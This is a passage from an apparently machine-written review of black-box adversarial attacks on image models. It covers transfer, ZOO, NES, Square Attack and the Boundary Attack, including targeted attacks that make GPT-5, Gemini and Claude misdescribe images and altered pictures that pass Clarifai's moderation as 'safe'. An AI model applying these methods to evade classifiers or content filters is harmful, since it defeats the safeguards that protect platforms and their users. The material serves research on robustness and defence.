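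Demontis and colleagues turned this into a formula. For a small change of L2 size ε, made along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε · cos θ · ‖∇ₓL‖₂

where ‖∇ₓL‖₂ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two models' gradients. For a white-box attacker the angle is zero and the cosine is 1. If the target's gradient has length 2 and ε is 1, the white-box attack raises the loss by 2, and a transfer attack with a cosine of 0.3 raises it by 0.6. The formula separates two reasons for success: a target with steep slopes is easy to fool from anywhere, and a surrogate whose gradient points the same way wastes less of the change.

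A third proposed factor is the stability of the surrogate's loss. If retraining the surrogate on a different sample of the same kind of data changes its loss a lot, an attack on it is likely to exploit a quirk that the target doesn't share. The loss varies less for simple, strongly regularised models (those whose training penalises complexity). In tests on telling 8s from 9s, such models made better surrogates on average than complex models of the same type, even with a fifth of the training data. The attacker sent no queries to the target in these tests. Similar patterns held for software that detects malicious Android apps.

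In these experiments, attacks transferred better when the gradients were better aligned, but an attacker can't measure the alignment without the target's gradient. The evidence also comes from small models with two classes. In contrast, Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their large ImageNet networks were almost perpendicular to each other, with cosines close to 0, which at first seems to leave almost nothing to transfer.

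The two findings can be reconciled because a cosine close to zero can still be well above chance. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of less than 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would be about 20 times larger than chance, though it would still look like zero on most charts. By the formula, a transfer attack with an RMSD of 23 and a cosine of 0.05 would have the same effect as a white-box attack with an RMSD of 1.15, and white-box attacks on these networks succeeded with an RMSD below 2. The 0.05 is only an illustration, and the formula becomes unreliable for changes this large, but the calculation suggests why transfer to large networks needs so much more change than a white-box attack.

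A second explanation concerns the models' decision boundaries. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues asked in how many independent directions an attacker can move an image and still fool a model. The gradient is the most effective direction, but a less effective one may be enough. If a direction needs only a fraction α of the gradient's effect, there can be up to 1/α² such perpendicular directions, or one per input value if that is fewer. For α = 0.15, the limit is 44.

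Tramèr and colleagues searched for these directions in two simple networks trained on digits, with changes of L2 size up to 5. They found 44 on average in the first network, and about 25 of them also fooled the second. When they combined the directions at random, 89% of the combinations fooled the second network. With so many ways to fool each model, some are likely to work on both. With convolutional networks, they found about 15 directions in the first, and only 2 of them also fooled the second, though 63% of random combinations still fooled it.

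They also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. Moving from a digit in an adversarial direction, they reached one neural network's boundary at an average distance of 1.64. A second network's boundary was only 0.32 away from the first. An attacker who stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes may fall just short of the target's boundary, but one who goes a little further will usually cross both. This is why transfer attacks commonly use the whole permitted change instead of looking for the smallest one that fools the surrogate.

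Transfer is not inevitable, however, even between two models that are both easy to fool. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a linear and a quadratic model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s. On ordinary digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred. They then marked two central pixels in every image so that the pixels had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. The quadratic model can identify the digit from the product of the two values, while a linear model can't use the mark. Replacing one digit's mark with the other's now fooled only the quadratic model, and the usual adversarial changes fooled only the linear one.

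The experiment suggests that transfer depends on the models having learned the same features. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* summarises a 2019 argument by Ilyas and co-workers that images contain "non-robust features", patterns that help with classification but that small changes can alter. Models trained for the same task tend to use similar patterns, so an attack on them in one model affects the others. This account fits with aligned gradients and nearby boundaries, since models that rely on the same patterns should have both.

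Transfer attacks are hard for a defender to test against because an attacker needs only one surrogate that works. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that complete testing may be infeasible, since a tester would have to find every region where the target shares a weakness with some possible surrogate.

### How reliable transfer is now

The standard objection to transfer is that it is unreliable. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, an early version of their 2018 paper, described previous methods, including surrogates, as "either unreliable or query-inefficient". Results at the time supported this criticism. Kurakin and colleagues reported that the share of examples that transfer ranges "from a few percent to almost 100%", depending on the two models, the data and other factors. An attacker who sends no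 queries can't tell in advance whether the share will be high or low.

Commercial systems that accept images are now often vision-language models, which answer in sentences. The closest thing to a targeted attack on them is to make the model describe a different picture from the one a person sees. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tried this on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 100 pairs of images, changing no pixel by more than 16 levels out of 255. Their method, VISTA, has two versions, which both compute the changes using an ensemble of open models. VISTA-Proxy never queries the commercial model before the final test, while VISTA-Victim first sends it 121 queries per image. They also ran earlier transfer attacks, including AnyAttack, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, on the same three targets.

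The first figure in each table cell is the share of images for which the model's description was similar enough to its description of the intended picture. The second is the share for which the description contained or implied all three keywords chosen in advance for the intended picture.

| Attack | Queries to the target | GPT-5 | Gemini-3.5-Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | None | 5% / 1% | 31% / 0% | 8% / 2% |
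| M-Attack | None | 96% / 24% | 81% / 14% | 9% / 1% |
| FOA-Attack | None | 92% / 30% | 84% / 13% | 20% / 3% |
| VISTA-Proxy | None | 93% / 19% | 81% / 16% | 64% / 10% |
| VISTA-Victim | 121 per image | 97% / 22% | 85% / 17% | 70% / 13% |

By the first measure, targeted attacks rarely used to transfer to commercial models, but now they usually transfer to two of these. That measure is lenient, since it counts a similarity score of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 as success. People who checked 300 of the verdicts agreed with 93.7% of them, but a description can pass while getting much of the intended scene wrong. VISTA-Proxy got at least one of the three keywords into 88% of GPT-5's descriptions, at least two into 35% and all three into 19%. An attacker can usually get GPT-5 to describe something like the chosen scene, but usually not with several specific details.

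Success rates still vary greatly between targets. M-Attack worked on 96% of images against GPT-5 and 9% against Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a test on GPT-5 alone would have greatly overstated its success on Claude. VISTA-Proxy narrowed the gap by using an open vision-language model to find which parts of a picture most affect its description, and reached 64% on Claude without querying it. That rate was measured on 100 images, so its margin of error is about nine points either way.

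Newer models can be harder to attack by transfer. In a test reported in *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), an attacker used an open model called ALBEF to alter pairs of pictures and captions, and smaller OpenAI models then judged whether each pair matched. An established attack, SGA, succeeded on 69% of pairs against GPT-4.1-Nano but on 33% against GPT-5-Nano. For the Mini versions, the rate fell from 69% to 47%. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) describes direct transfer as less effective on commercial models than on open ones, because commercial models differ more from the available surrogates. Its tests on commercial models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4, therefore combine several surrogates and vary the input image during the attack.

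The objection that transfer is unreliable now applies mainly to attackers who need a precise result or face an unfamiliar model. Targeted transfer no longer generally fails on commercial systems. Queries help, but less than the objection implies. VISTA-Victim sent 121 queries per image, which raised its success rate by four points on GPT-5 and Gemini-3.5-Flash and by six on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

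## The case for estimating gradients from output scores

A transfer attack is weaker wherever the surrogate's gradient differs from the target's. If the target returns scores, attackers can avoid this problem by estimating the target's own gradient from how much the scores change when they change the input slightly. With enough of these measurements, they can run an ordinary white-box attack on a model whose internals are hidden. Chen and colleagues call this "pseudo back propagation". It requires no surrogate, training data or guess about the target's architecture.

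Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one pass, while an attacker who sees only scores has to query the model for each measurement. The case for score-based attacks therefore depends on how much of the gradient an attacker needs.

### Measuring a slope with two queries

Let f be a loss that the attacker computes from the scores. To find how f changes with the i-th input value, the attacker raises that value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and queries the target both times. A Taylor expansion shows what the two answers contain:

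f(x + h·eᵢ) = f(x) + h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ + (h³/6)·f‴ + …

f(x − h·eᵢ) = f(x) − h·f′ + (h²/2)·f″ − (h³/6)·f‴ + …

Here eᵢ is a list with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and f′, f″ and f‴ are the first three derivatives with respect to that value. Subtracting the second line from the first removes f(x) and f″. Dividing by 2h gives the symmetric finite difference:

f′ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

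The remaining error is about (h²/6)·f‴, so halving h cuts it to a quarter. A one-sided version, [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h, needs only about half as many queries because it can reuse one query of f(x) for every coordinate, but halving h only halves its error.

The cat photograph has scores of 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 for fox. The loss is the logarithm of the cat score minus the logarithm of the dog score, which is 1.030 at the start and turns negative once dog overtakes cat. Suppose that brightening one value by 0.01 gives scores of 0.698 for cat and 0.252 for dog, and darkening it by 0.01 gives 0.702 and 0.248. The losses are then 1.0188 and 1.0405. Their difference, −0.0217, divided by 0.02 gives a slope of about −1.09, so the attacker should brighten this value to lower the loss.

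Estimating one slope with a symmetric difference takes two queries. An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 input values, so the whole gradient takes 2 × 268,203 = 536,406 queries. The one-sided version takes 268,204. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives the same figure for this network. At 20 milliseconds per query, the symmetric version would take almost three hours per gradient, and a targeted attack can need hundreds of gradients.

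Small images require far fewer queries. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 values and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so a full gradient takes 1,568 or 6,144 queries. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms* (2018), Bhagoji, He and colleagues used gradients measured this way in the fast gradient sign method. A single step fooled the target on 92.9% of digits, with the change to each pixel value limited to 0.3, and on 86.0% of CIFAR-10 images, with a limit of 8 brightness levels. Taking many smaller steps and remeasuring the gradient before each one raised both rates to 100%, but required about 62,000 queries per image. Targeted attacks using measured gradients on two CIFAR-10 networks also succeeded every time, and changed the images by almost exactly as much as the white-box attack did.

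However, the scores have to be precise. Chen and colleagues set h to 0.0001, a hundredth of the change in the example above. The cat score would then change by only 0.00002, which would not be visible if the service displayed two decimal places. When Bhagoji and colleagues rounded the target's probabilities to two decimals and kept the attack's settings the same, none of their gradient estimation attacks succeeded on more than 28% of images. They did not test whether larger changes to the input would produce score changes that were still visible after rounding. *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019) proposes a related defence, adding randomness to the outputs.

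### ZOO

Chen and colleagues named their attack ZOO, after zeroth-order optimization, which uses only a function's values and never its gradient. They took the Carlini-Wagner attack and replaced the parts that need access to the network. For a target class t and an original image x₀, the attacker looks for the image x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖₂² + c · f(x)

f(x) = max{ log F(x)ⱼ − log F(x)ₜ, −κ }, where j is the highest-scoring class other than t

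As in the original attack, the constant c weights the penalty f(x) against the distance from x₀. Chen and colleagues normally set κ to zero, so the penalty stops falling once the target class's score equals the highest score among the other classes.

Carlini and Wagner's version of f uses logits, which the target does not return, but the attacker can use the logarithms of the probabilities instead. Softmax divides the exponential of each logit by the same sum, so the logarithm of a class's probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all classes. The constant cancels when the attacker subtracts one logarithm from another. In the cat example, the logits for cat and dog differ by 2.64 − 1.61 = 1.03, and so do the logarithms of their probabilities.

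Logarithms also help when a network assigns nearly all the probability to one class. Inception-v3 gave one of the test photographs a 97.0% probability of being a bagel and a 0.0006% probability of being a grand piano. Doubling the piano's probability would raise it by only 0.000006, which is tiny compared with 0.97, but would raise its natural logarithm by 0.69.

The attacker then minimises the total by coordinate descent, which means adjusting a few input values at a time without waiting for the rest of the gradient. In each iteration, ZOO picks 128 values at random, spends 256 queries on their slopes and changes all 128. The size of each change comes from Adam, a standard update rule that takes account of earlier slopes. Chen and colleagues also tried Newton's method, which uses the curvature:

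f″ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − 2f(x) + f(x − h·eᵢ)] / h²

This needs only one extra query per iteration, for the unaltered f(x). But Adam usually took less time and produced smaller changes.

For digits and CIFAR-10 images this was enough. ImageNet photographs have so many input values that Chen and colleagues added three shortcuts.

The attacker can first reduce the attack space by designing a small noise image of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, enlarging it to 299 × 299 pixels by interpolation and adding it to the photograph. The photograph keeps its full resolution, but the number of slopes to measure falls from 268,203 to 3,072, a factor of 87. However, noise this coarse may be unable to fool the target.

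A hierarchical schedule deals with that problem. The attacker starts with 32 × 32 noise and, when progress slows, enlarges the noise found so far to 64 × 64 and later to 128 × 128. Each enlargement allows finer changes and keeps the progress already made.

For the larger noise images, ZOO also uses importance sampling to decide which values to measure. It divides the image into regions of 8 × 8 values and samples more often from those where the noise has changed most. These regions tend to lie around the main object, where a change is more likely to matter than in a corner.

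### What ZOO achieved

Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack and with two attacks on surrogate models. They trained the surrogates using Papernot's method, starting from 150 images. The table shows success rates.

| Attack | MNIST, untargeted | MNIST, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
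| ZOO with Adam | 100% | 98.9% | 100% | 96.8% |
| Surrogate, fast gradient sign | 40.6% | 7.5% | 76.1% | 11.5% |
| Surrogate, Carlini-Wagner | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25.3% | 5.3% |

ZOO's perturbations were also only slightly larger than the white-box attack's. In untargeted attacks, the average L2 norm was 1.50 for ZOO and 1.48 for the white-box attack on MNIST, and 0.20 and 0.18 respectively on CIFAR-10.

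The comparison with surrogates is less reliable. The fast gradient sign method fooled the CIFAR-10 target on 76.1% of images, but it was allowed to change each value by up to 0.4, which is very visible in a photograph. On digits, Papernot and colleagues' surrogate fooled MetaMind's classifier with 84% of its examples at a limit of 0.3, while Chen and colleagues' version reached only 40.6% at 0.4. The targets were different networks, which may explain part of the gap, but the table probably understates what transfer attacks can do. The evidence for ZOO is stronger on targeted attacks, where every surrogate result in the table is below 27%.

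On Inception-v3, Chen and colleagues attacked 150 photographs using only the 32 × 32 noise. They stopped after 1,500 iterations, which took about 20 minutes and 384,000 queries per photograph, fewer queries than a single full gradient would need. ZOO fooled the network on 88.9% of the photographs, compared with 100% for the white-box attack. ZOO's changes were about three times as large, with an average L2 norm of 1.20 against 0.37. Spread over 268,203 values, a norm of 1.20 is a root mean square change of only about 0.6 brightness levels out of 255. The transferred images of Liu and colleagues had needed changes of about 17 levels even with an ensemble of surrogates, and this difference in precision is the best argument for using the target's own gradient.

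Chen and colleagues reported no surrogate attack results for Inception-v3 because they thought it impractical to train a large enough surrogate from the target's labels. Liu and colleagues had avoided that problem by downloading trained networks, but ZOO's tests did not include that approach.

Chen and colleagues reported a targeted attack on Inception-v3 for only one photograph, of a bagel, which they chose because the untargeted attack had failed on it. Their target label was "grand piano", and they used every shortcut. The first success came at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries, and the full run of 20,000 iterations took more than four hours. By the end, the bagel's probability had fallen from 97% to about 0.6%, and the piano's had risen to just above that. Since "grand piano" was then the top label, no class had a probability much above 0.6%, so the attack had left the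 network highly uncertain rather than confident in the piano label. The attack failed without the hierarchical schedule, and removing importance sampling delayed the first success by about 2,200 iterations. One photograph can't establish a success rate, but this result shows why later researchers concentrated on reducing the number of queries.

### How rough a gradient can be

The fast gradient sign method still works when many of the signs are wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They gave the attack the correct sign for a random 20% of the input values and chose the other signs at random. About half of those random signs were also correct, so the attack had about 60% of all the signs right, compared with 50% for pure noise. A single step of 0.05 fooled the network on more than 60% of the photographs.

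An attacker can therefore measure several slopes at once and accept some errors. Bhagoji and colleagues divided the input values into random groups of eight, changed all eight together and assigned the average slope to each value. For example, if a group of four has slopes of 0.9, 0.4, −0.2 and 0.5, the average is 0.4, so the attacker raises all four values, which is right for three of them. A step of ε raises the loss by 1.6ε, where four correct signs would have raised it by 2.0ε. The attacker gets 80% of the effect with a quarter of the queries, but would get much less from a group whose slopes cancel.

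With groups of eight, estimating a gradient took 196 queries for a digit and 768 for a CIFAR-10 image. One step using this rough gradient fooled the target on 61.5% of digits and 66.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Repeated steps raised this to 98.4% and 99.0%, with about 8,000 queries per image instead of about 62,000. Bhagoji and colleagues also grouped values by principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns of variation in a collection of images. This worked better for single steps, but it requires data resembling the target's training set, and one of the main attractions of score-based attacks is that they don't need such data.

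They then tried random grouping on Clarifai's model for detecting indecent images, which returns a confidence score for each category. The attack succeeded on 20 of 21 images, taking about 200 queries and a minute per image. On a second Clarifai model, for content moderation, they changed each pixel value in a picture of a white drug and a syringe by up to 16 brightness levels. The model labelled the original "drug" with a confidence of 1.0 and the altered picture "safe" with a confidence of 0.67. The sample is small and the models have few categories, but the attackers knew nothing about Clarifai's training data.

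### Random directions instead of single pixels

Ilyas and colleagues went further and changed every input value in every query. Their method comes from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of optimization techniques that try random variations around the current point and move towards the better ones. For a target class with probability P(x), they estimate the gradient as

g = (1 / 2nσ) · Σ [P(x + σuᵢ) − P(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ, summed over i = 1 to n

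Each uᵢ is a random direction with one number per input value, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The constant σ, set to 0.001, keeps the changes small. The term in square brackets is a symmetric finite difference that measures the slope along uᵢ instead of along a single pixel. Multiplying the result by uᵢ turns it back into a change to the image, and the sum averages over the n directions.

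An example with two pixels shows how this recovers a gradient. Suppose the true slopes are 3 and 1. The attacker measures 3 + 1 = 4 along the direction (1, 1), and multiplying this by the direction gives (4, 4). The measurement along (1, −1) is 3 − 1 = 2, which gives (2, −2). The average of the two results is (3, 1), the true gradient. The first pair of queries alone gave the right sign for both pixels, whereas two queries on a single pixel would have given no information about the other.

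The advantage of random directions grows with the number of pixels. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries per gradient estimate, enough to test 25 directions. Suppose the score is equally sensitive to each of the 268,203 values in an Inception-v3 image. Testing single values would show the attacker which way to move 25 of them. Testing random directions gives an estimate for every value, but only about 50.4% of the estimated signs are correct, or roughly 2,000 more right than wrong. If each value moves by the same small amount, changing all of them this way has about 80 times the effect of changing just the 25.

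This calculation relies on the L-infinity limit, under which changing one pixel does not reduce how much the attacker can change the others. Under an L2 limit, where all changes count towards a shared total, 25 random directions would do no better on average than 25 random pixels. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that NES needs a hundredth to a thousandth as many queries as ZOO, but they used an L-infinity limit while ZOO minimises the L2 norm, and they said this difference prevented a direct comparison.

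A gradient estimate from 25 directions is poor, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.01 to the true gradient. The attack still works because the attacker draws new directions at each step, so over hundreds of steps the errors largely cancel while the correct part adds up. A surrogate's errors tend to persist from step to step, so repeating the attack does not average them out.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack on Inception-v3 with 1,000 photographs. They chose a target class for each at random and allowed no pixel value to change by more than 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the photographs, with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate one full gradient by symmetric differences. In the first version of the paper, they reported a mean of 24,780 queries, so a minority of photographs must have taken far more than the median. On CIFAR-10, the success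 rate was 99.6%, with a mean of 4,910 queries.

The first version also uses the same estimator for a harder task, creating images meant to fool the network even when rotated by up to 30 degrees. Across ten photographs, with a limit of 0.1, the network gave the chosen label to an average of 95.7% of the rotated copies, but each photograph took an average of 3.78 million queries.

Other researchers moved from single pixels to random directions. *AutoZOOM* (2018) averages slopes along several random directions. It also uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and restore them. *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples* (2018) found that the distribution from which the attacker draws the directions made little difference.

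Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry explained why. They proved that NES gives nearly the same answer as least squares, a classical method for fitting unknown quantities to measurements, and that least squares is already optimal for an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient beforehand. To do better, the attacker has to bring in some prior knowledge, and they found two kinds that require no access to the target:

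- Gradients change little from one step to the next. Along the path of an NES attack, successive gradients had a cosine of about 0.9, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next.
- Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar slopes, as they tend to have similar colours. The attacker can estimate one slope for a whole square tile of pixels.

They built both into an attack based on bandit optimization, which improves a running guess from one limited observation at a time. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, with an L-infinity limit and at most 10,000 queries per image, NES failed on 22.2% of images and the bandit attack on 4.6%. On the images where NES succeeded, it used an average of 1,735 queries and the bandit attack used 703. Under an L2 limit, NES failed on 34.4% of images and the bandit attack on 15.5%.

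### When the target returns only its top scores

All of these estimates need a score that the attacker can observe. If a service returns only its top few scores, an attacker who wants it to label the cat photograph "fox" will usually have no "fox" score to estimate a gradient from.

The partial-information attack of Ilyas and colleagues solves this by starting at the other end, with a photograph that the target already labels "fox". The attacker gradually turns it into the cat photograph while keeping "fox" on the list:

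1. Take the fox photograph and move every input value to within 0.5 of the corresponding value in the cat photograph.
2. Estimate the gradient of the fox score with NES.
3. Take a step that raises the fox score, tighten the limit slightly (by 0.001 at first), and move any value outside the new limit back inside it.
4. If "fox" has dropped off the list, retry with a smaller step. If even very small steps fail, undo the tightening and tighten by half as much next time.
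5. Repeat from step 2 until no value differs from the cat photograph by more than 0.05 and "fox" is the top label.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 0.90 in the fox photograph and 0.20 in the cat photograph. The first step lowers the brightness from 0.90 to 0.70, and later steps lower it further as the limit tightens, until it is no higher than 0.25. A person now sees the cat, but "fox" has stayed on the target's list, so the attacker could measure its score at every step.

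The attack works even when the target model returns only its top label and that label's score. In that case, the model must classify the image as a "fox" throughout the attack. Against Inception-v3, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 photographs, with a median of 49,624 queries. Hiding the other scores meant that the attack needed about four times as many queries.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the method on Google Cloud Vision, which returned scores for up to ten labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and ended with a picture of skiers that Google labelled "dog" with a score of 91%, followed by "dog like mammal" and "snow". The limit was 0.1, twice that used on Inception-v3.

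Ilyas and colleagues contrast their success rates of 99.2% and 93.6% with the 18% of targeted images that Liu and colleagues had transferred to Clarifai. This comparison favours score-based attacks too much, because the 18% comes from an unfamiliar commercial service, while the higher rates come from Inception-v3, a standard network that Ilyas and colleagues ran themselves. On Google's service they gave one targeted example, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it works.

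### Searching without a gradient

An attacker can also use scores without estimating a gradient. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) described such an attack several months before ZOO was published. The attack needs only the top label and the probability of the correct class, and it changes very few pixels.

They first altered single pixels at random, which was often enough to change the label of a small image, but the new pixel sometimes had a value that no real image could contain. To stay within the valid range, they turned to local search. The attacker picks 10% of the pixels at random, changes each one strongly in a separate query, and notes how far the correct class's probability falls. The attacker then makes a lasting change to the five pixels with the greatest effect. Each later round tests only pixels near the previous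 five, and the search stops when the label changes or after 150 rounds.

On CIFAR-10, this raised one network's error rate from 11.65% to 97.63%, and successful attacks altered 3.75% of the pixels on average. On ImageNet, it raised the error rate of the VGG CNN-S network from 58.27% to 93.59% by changing less than half a percent of the pixels. The final error rate overstates the attack's success, because the network had already misclassified more than half of the photographs. The attack fooled it on about 85% of those it had labelled correctly. For a deeper VGG network, the share was only about 48%.

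The 75,000 queries per image that Bhagoji and colleagues report for local search is the maximum, reached only if the attack runs all 150 rounds of 500 queries. A successful attack on the CIFAR-10 network changed about 38 pixels on average, which takes about eight rounds and fewer than 4,000 queries.

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan describe their search as an implicit approximation to the gradient, and they have some evidence for this. They ranked the pixels of ImageNet photographs by the true slope of the correct class's probability. The top tenth of the ranking contained more than 23% of the pixels that the search had chosen, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This overlap is modest, so the search also succeeded with many pixels that ranked lower.

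Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, got much better results from an even simpler search. For an L-infinity limit of ε, it works like this:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe, shift each colour channel up or down by ε at random.
2. Choose a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε relative to the original image.
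3. Query the target, and keep the new square if the correct class's lead over its nearest rival has shrunk. Otherwise restore the old values.
4. Repeat with new squares, making them smaller as the attack goes on, and stop when the label changes.

The design follows from two observations. Successful changes under an L-infinity limit usually push almost every value all the way to the limit, so trying intermediate values wastes queries. Convolutional networks are especially sensitive to stripes and to patches that shift in the same direction. With a budget of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area of the squares eight times, first after 10 queries and last after 8,000. This moves the search from coarse changes to fine ones, similar to ZOO's hierarchical schedule.

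In untargeted attacks on several ImageNet networks, Square Attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best previous L-infinity attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that it sometimes beat white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, which is possible because gradient masking misleads any attacker who follows the gradient, whether computed or estimated. Square Attack instead uses random search, which compares only the scores before and after each change. It did better by using the scores directly, even though the original argument for score-based attacks was that scores let an attacker reconstruct the gradient.

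*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) names gradient estimation and random search, such as Square Attack, as the two common ways to attack a model through its scores. It describes score-based attacks as generally stronger than decision-based ones and harder to defend against. Finite differences are also used outside attacks. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) uses them to detect images altered to pass as part of a model's training data. The detector scored 0.91 with the model's true gradients and about 0.82 with gradients estimated from the model's confidence scores, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

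## The case for attacks that need only the final label

Score-based attacks stop working if the target no longer returns scores. The label is harder to withhold, because a classifier that never reports its decision is of little use. For the reasons Brendel and colleagues gave, it is safest to assume that an attacker sees only the final decision of a deployed system, such as an autonomous car. An attack designed for that case also works on a system that returns scores, since the attacker can ignore them.

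Many researchers still hold this view. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), for example, calls decision-based attacks "the most realistic threat model". The attacker can also aim for any outcome that a query can confirm, such as removing the correct class from the top five or raising the number of errors in a transcript. Decision-based attacks don't require the model to have gradients. Cheng and colleagues attacked gradient-boosted decision trees, whose output is constant across whole regions and then jumps, so even a white-box attacker has no useful gradient to follow.

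Because most small changes leave the label as it was, label-only attacks work close to the decision boundary.

### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues' method, the Boundary Attack, starts with an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually makes it more like the original. For an untargeted attack, the starting image can be random noise, which the attacker redraws if the model happens to give it the original label. For a targeted attack, it is any photograph that the model assigns to the target class. Each iteration goes as follows:

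1. Take a small step in a random sideways direction, staying at the same distance from the original.
2. Query the model. If the label is no longer wrong, go back and try another direction.
3. If it is still wrong, take a small step straight towards the original and query again.
4. Keep the new image if the model still gets it wrong. Otherwise return to the image from before step 1.

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and the model labels it "cat" unless the first pixel is at least 3 brightness levels above its original value. We can describe each altered picture by the changes to its two pixels, so the original is (0, 0). The attack has reached (3, 4), which is on the boundary at a distance of 5 from the original.

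The attacker takes a sideways step along a circle of radius 5 around the original. A step in one direction reaches about (3.4, 3.7), where the label is still wrong. The attacker rejects a step in the other direction, to about (2.6, 4.3), because the label there is "cat" again. From (3.4, 3.7), the attacker moves 10% of the way towards the original, to about (3.1, 3.3). The label is still wrong there, and the distance has fallen from 5 to 4.5. Moving 20% of the way would have reached about (2.7, 3.0), which the model labels "cat". Further iterations lead towards (3, 0), the closest misclassified picture, at a distance of 3.

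The attacker adjusts both step sizes during the attack, basing the size of the sideways step on how often it succeeds. A short stretch of boundary is nearly flat, with the correct label on one side and wrong labels on the other. A short random sideways step from the boundary is about equally likely to land on either side, so around half of these steps should succeed, as one of the two did in the two-pixel example. If far fewer than half succeed, the steps are long enough for the boundary's curvature to matter, and the attacker shortens them. If about half or more succeed, the attacker lengthens them to make faster progress.

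The right size for the inward step depends on the angle between the boundary and the line to the original. At (3, 4) the boundary slants across that line, which leaves room to move inwards after a good sideways step. At (3, 0) the boundary is at a right angle to the line, so every inward step ends in "cat". The attacker shortens the inward step when inward steps fail too often, and the attack has converged when the step size is close to zero. Foolbox's documentation page *Decision-based attacks* gives a starting size of 1% for both steps and an adjustment factor of 1.5.

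The attack may not find the closest adversarial example. When Brendel and colleagues ran it ten times on one image, it converged to two solutions at similar distances from the original, so the starting noise made little difference to the size of the change.

### How it compared with white-box attacks

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with three white-box attacks. One was DeepFool, which treats the classifier as linear, steps towards the nearest class boundary and repeats. They divided the squared L2 norm of the change to each image by the number of input values, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and took the median over all images. The table gives the untargeted results in millionths, so 5.6 means 5.6 × 10⁻⁶, and smaller values are better for the attacker.

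| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, VGG-19 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 42,000 | 25 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| DeepFool | 4,300 | 5.8 | 0.19 | 0.075 | 0.052 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 2,200 | 7.5 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.076 |
| Boundary Attack | 3,600 | 5.6 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.065 |

The Boundary Attack found smaller changes than Carlini-Wagner everywhere except on MNIST. DeepFool did better than both on all three ImageNet networks.

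The Boundary Attack's win over Carlini-Wagner is open to dispute. Brendel and colleagues left Carlini-Wagner at its default settings, and Cheng and colleagues object to the use of a single value for the constant that weights the penalty against the distance. When Cheng and colleagues searched for the best constant for each image, on a CIFAR-10 network of the same design, the white-box attack's changes had an average L2 norm of 0.101, against 0.150 for the Boundary Attack after about 220,000 queries. Brendel and colleagues' median of 5.6 millionths corresponds to a norm of 0.13, which is also larger. A well-tuned white-box attack therefore probably finds smaller changes, but the gap is small given that the Boundary Attack uses only labels.

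On ImageNet, the changes were far smaller than an attacker needs. The ResNet-50 result corresponds to a root mean square change of 0.08 brightness levels out of 255. An ordinary image file stores whole levels, so saving such an image would round at least 97% of its values back to the original. Changes this small took an average of 1.2 million model calls, but an attacker can stop much earlier. In one targeted attack, a person could clearly recognise a tiger cat after about 10,000 calls, while the model still labelled the picture a Dalmatian.

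In targeted attacks, the Boundary Attack did slightly worse than Carlini-Wagner in all three comparisons. Its median squared distance from the original image, in millionths, was 6,500 against 4,800 on MNIST, 33 against 30 on CIFAR-10, and 9.9 against 5.7 on VGG-19. Squaring exaggerates the gap. In ordinary distance, the Boundary Attack's changes were about 16%, 5% and 32% larger.

### Resistance to noise as a substitute score

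Ilyas and colleagues developed another label-only attack at about the same time. To run their fox-to-cat attack without scores, they used the image's resistance to random noise as a measure of how firmly it was a "fox". Nearly every noisy copy of an image well inside the fox region keeps the label, but many copies of an image near the boundary lose it.

The attacker first converts the target label's place on the returned list into a number:

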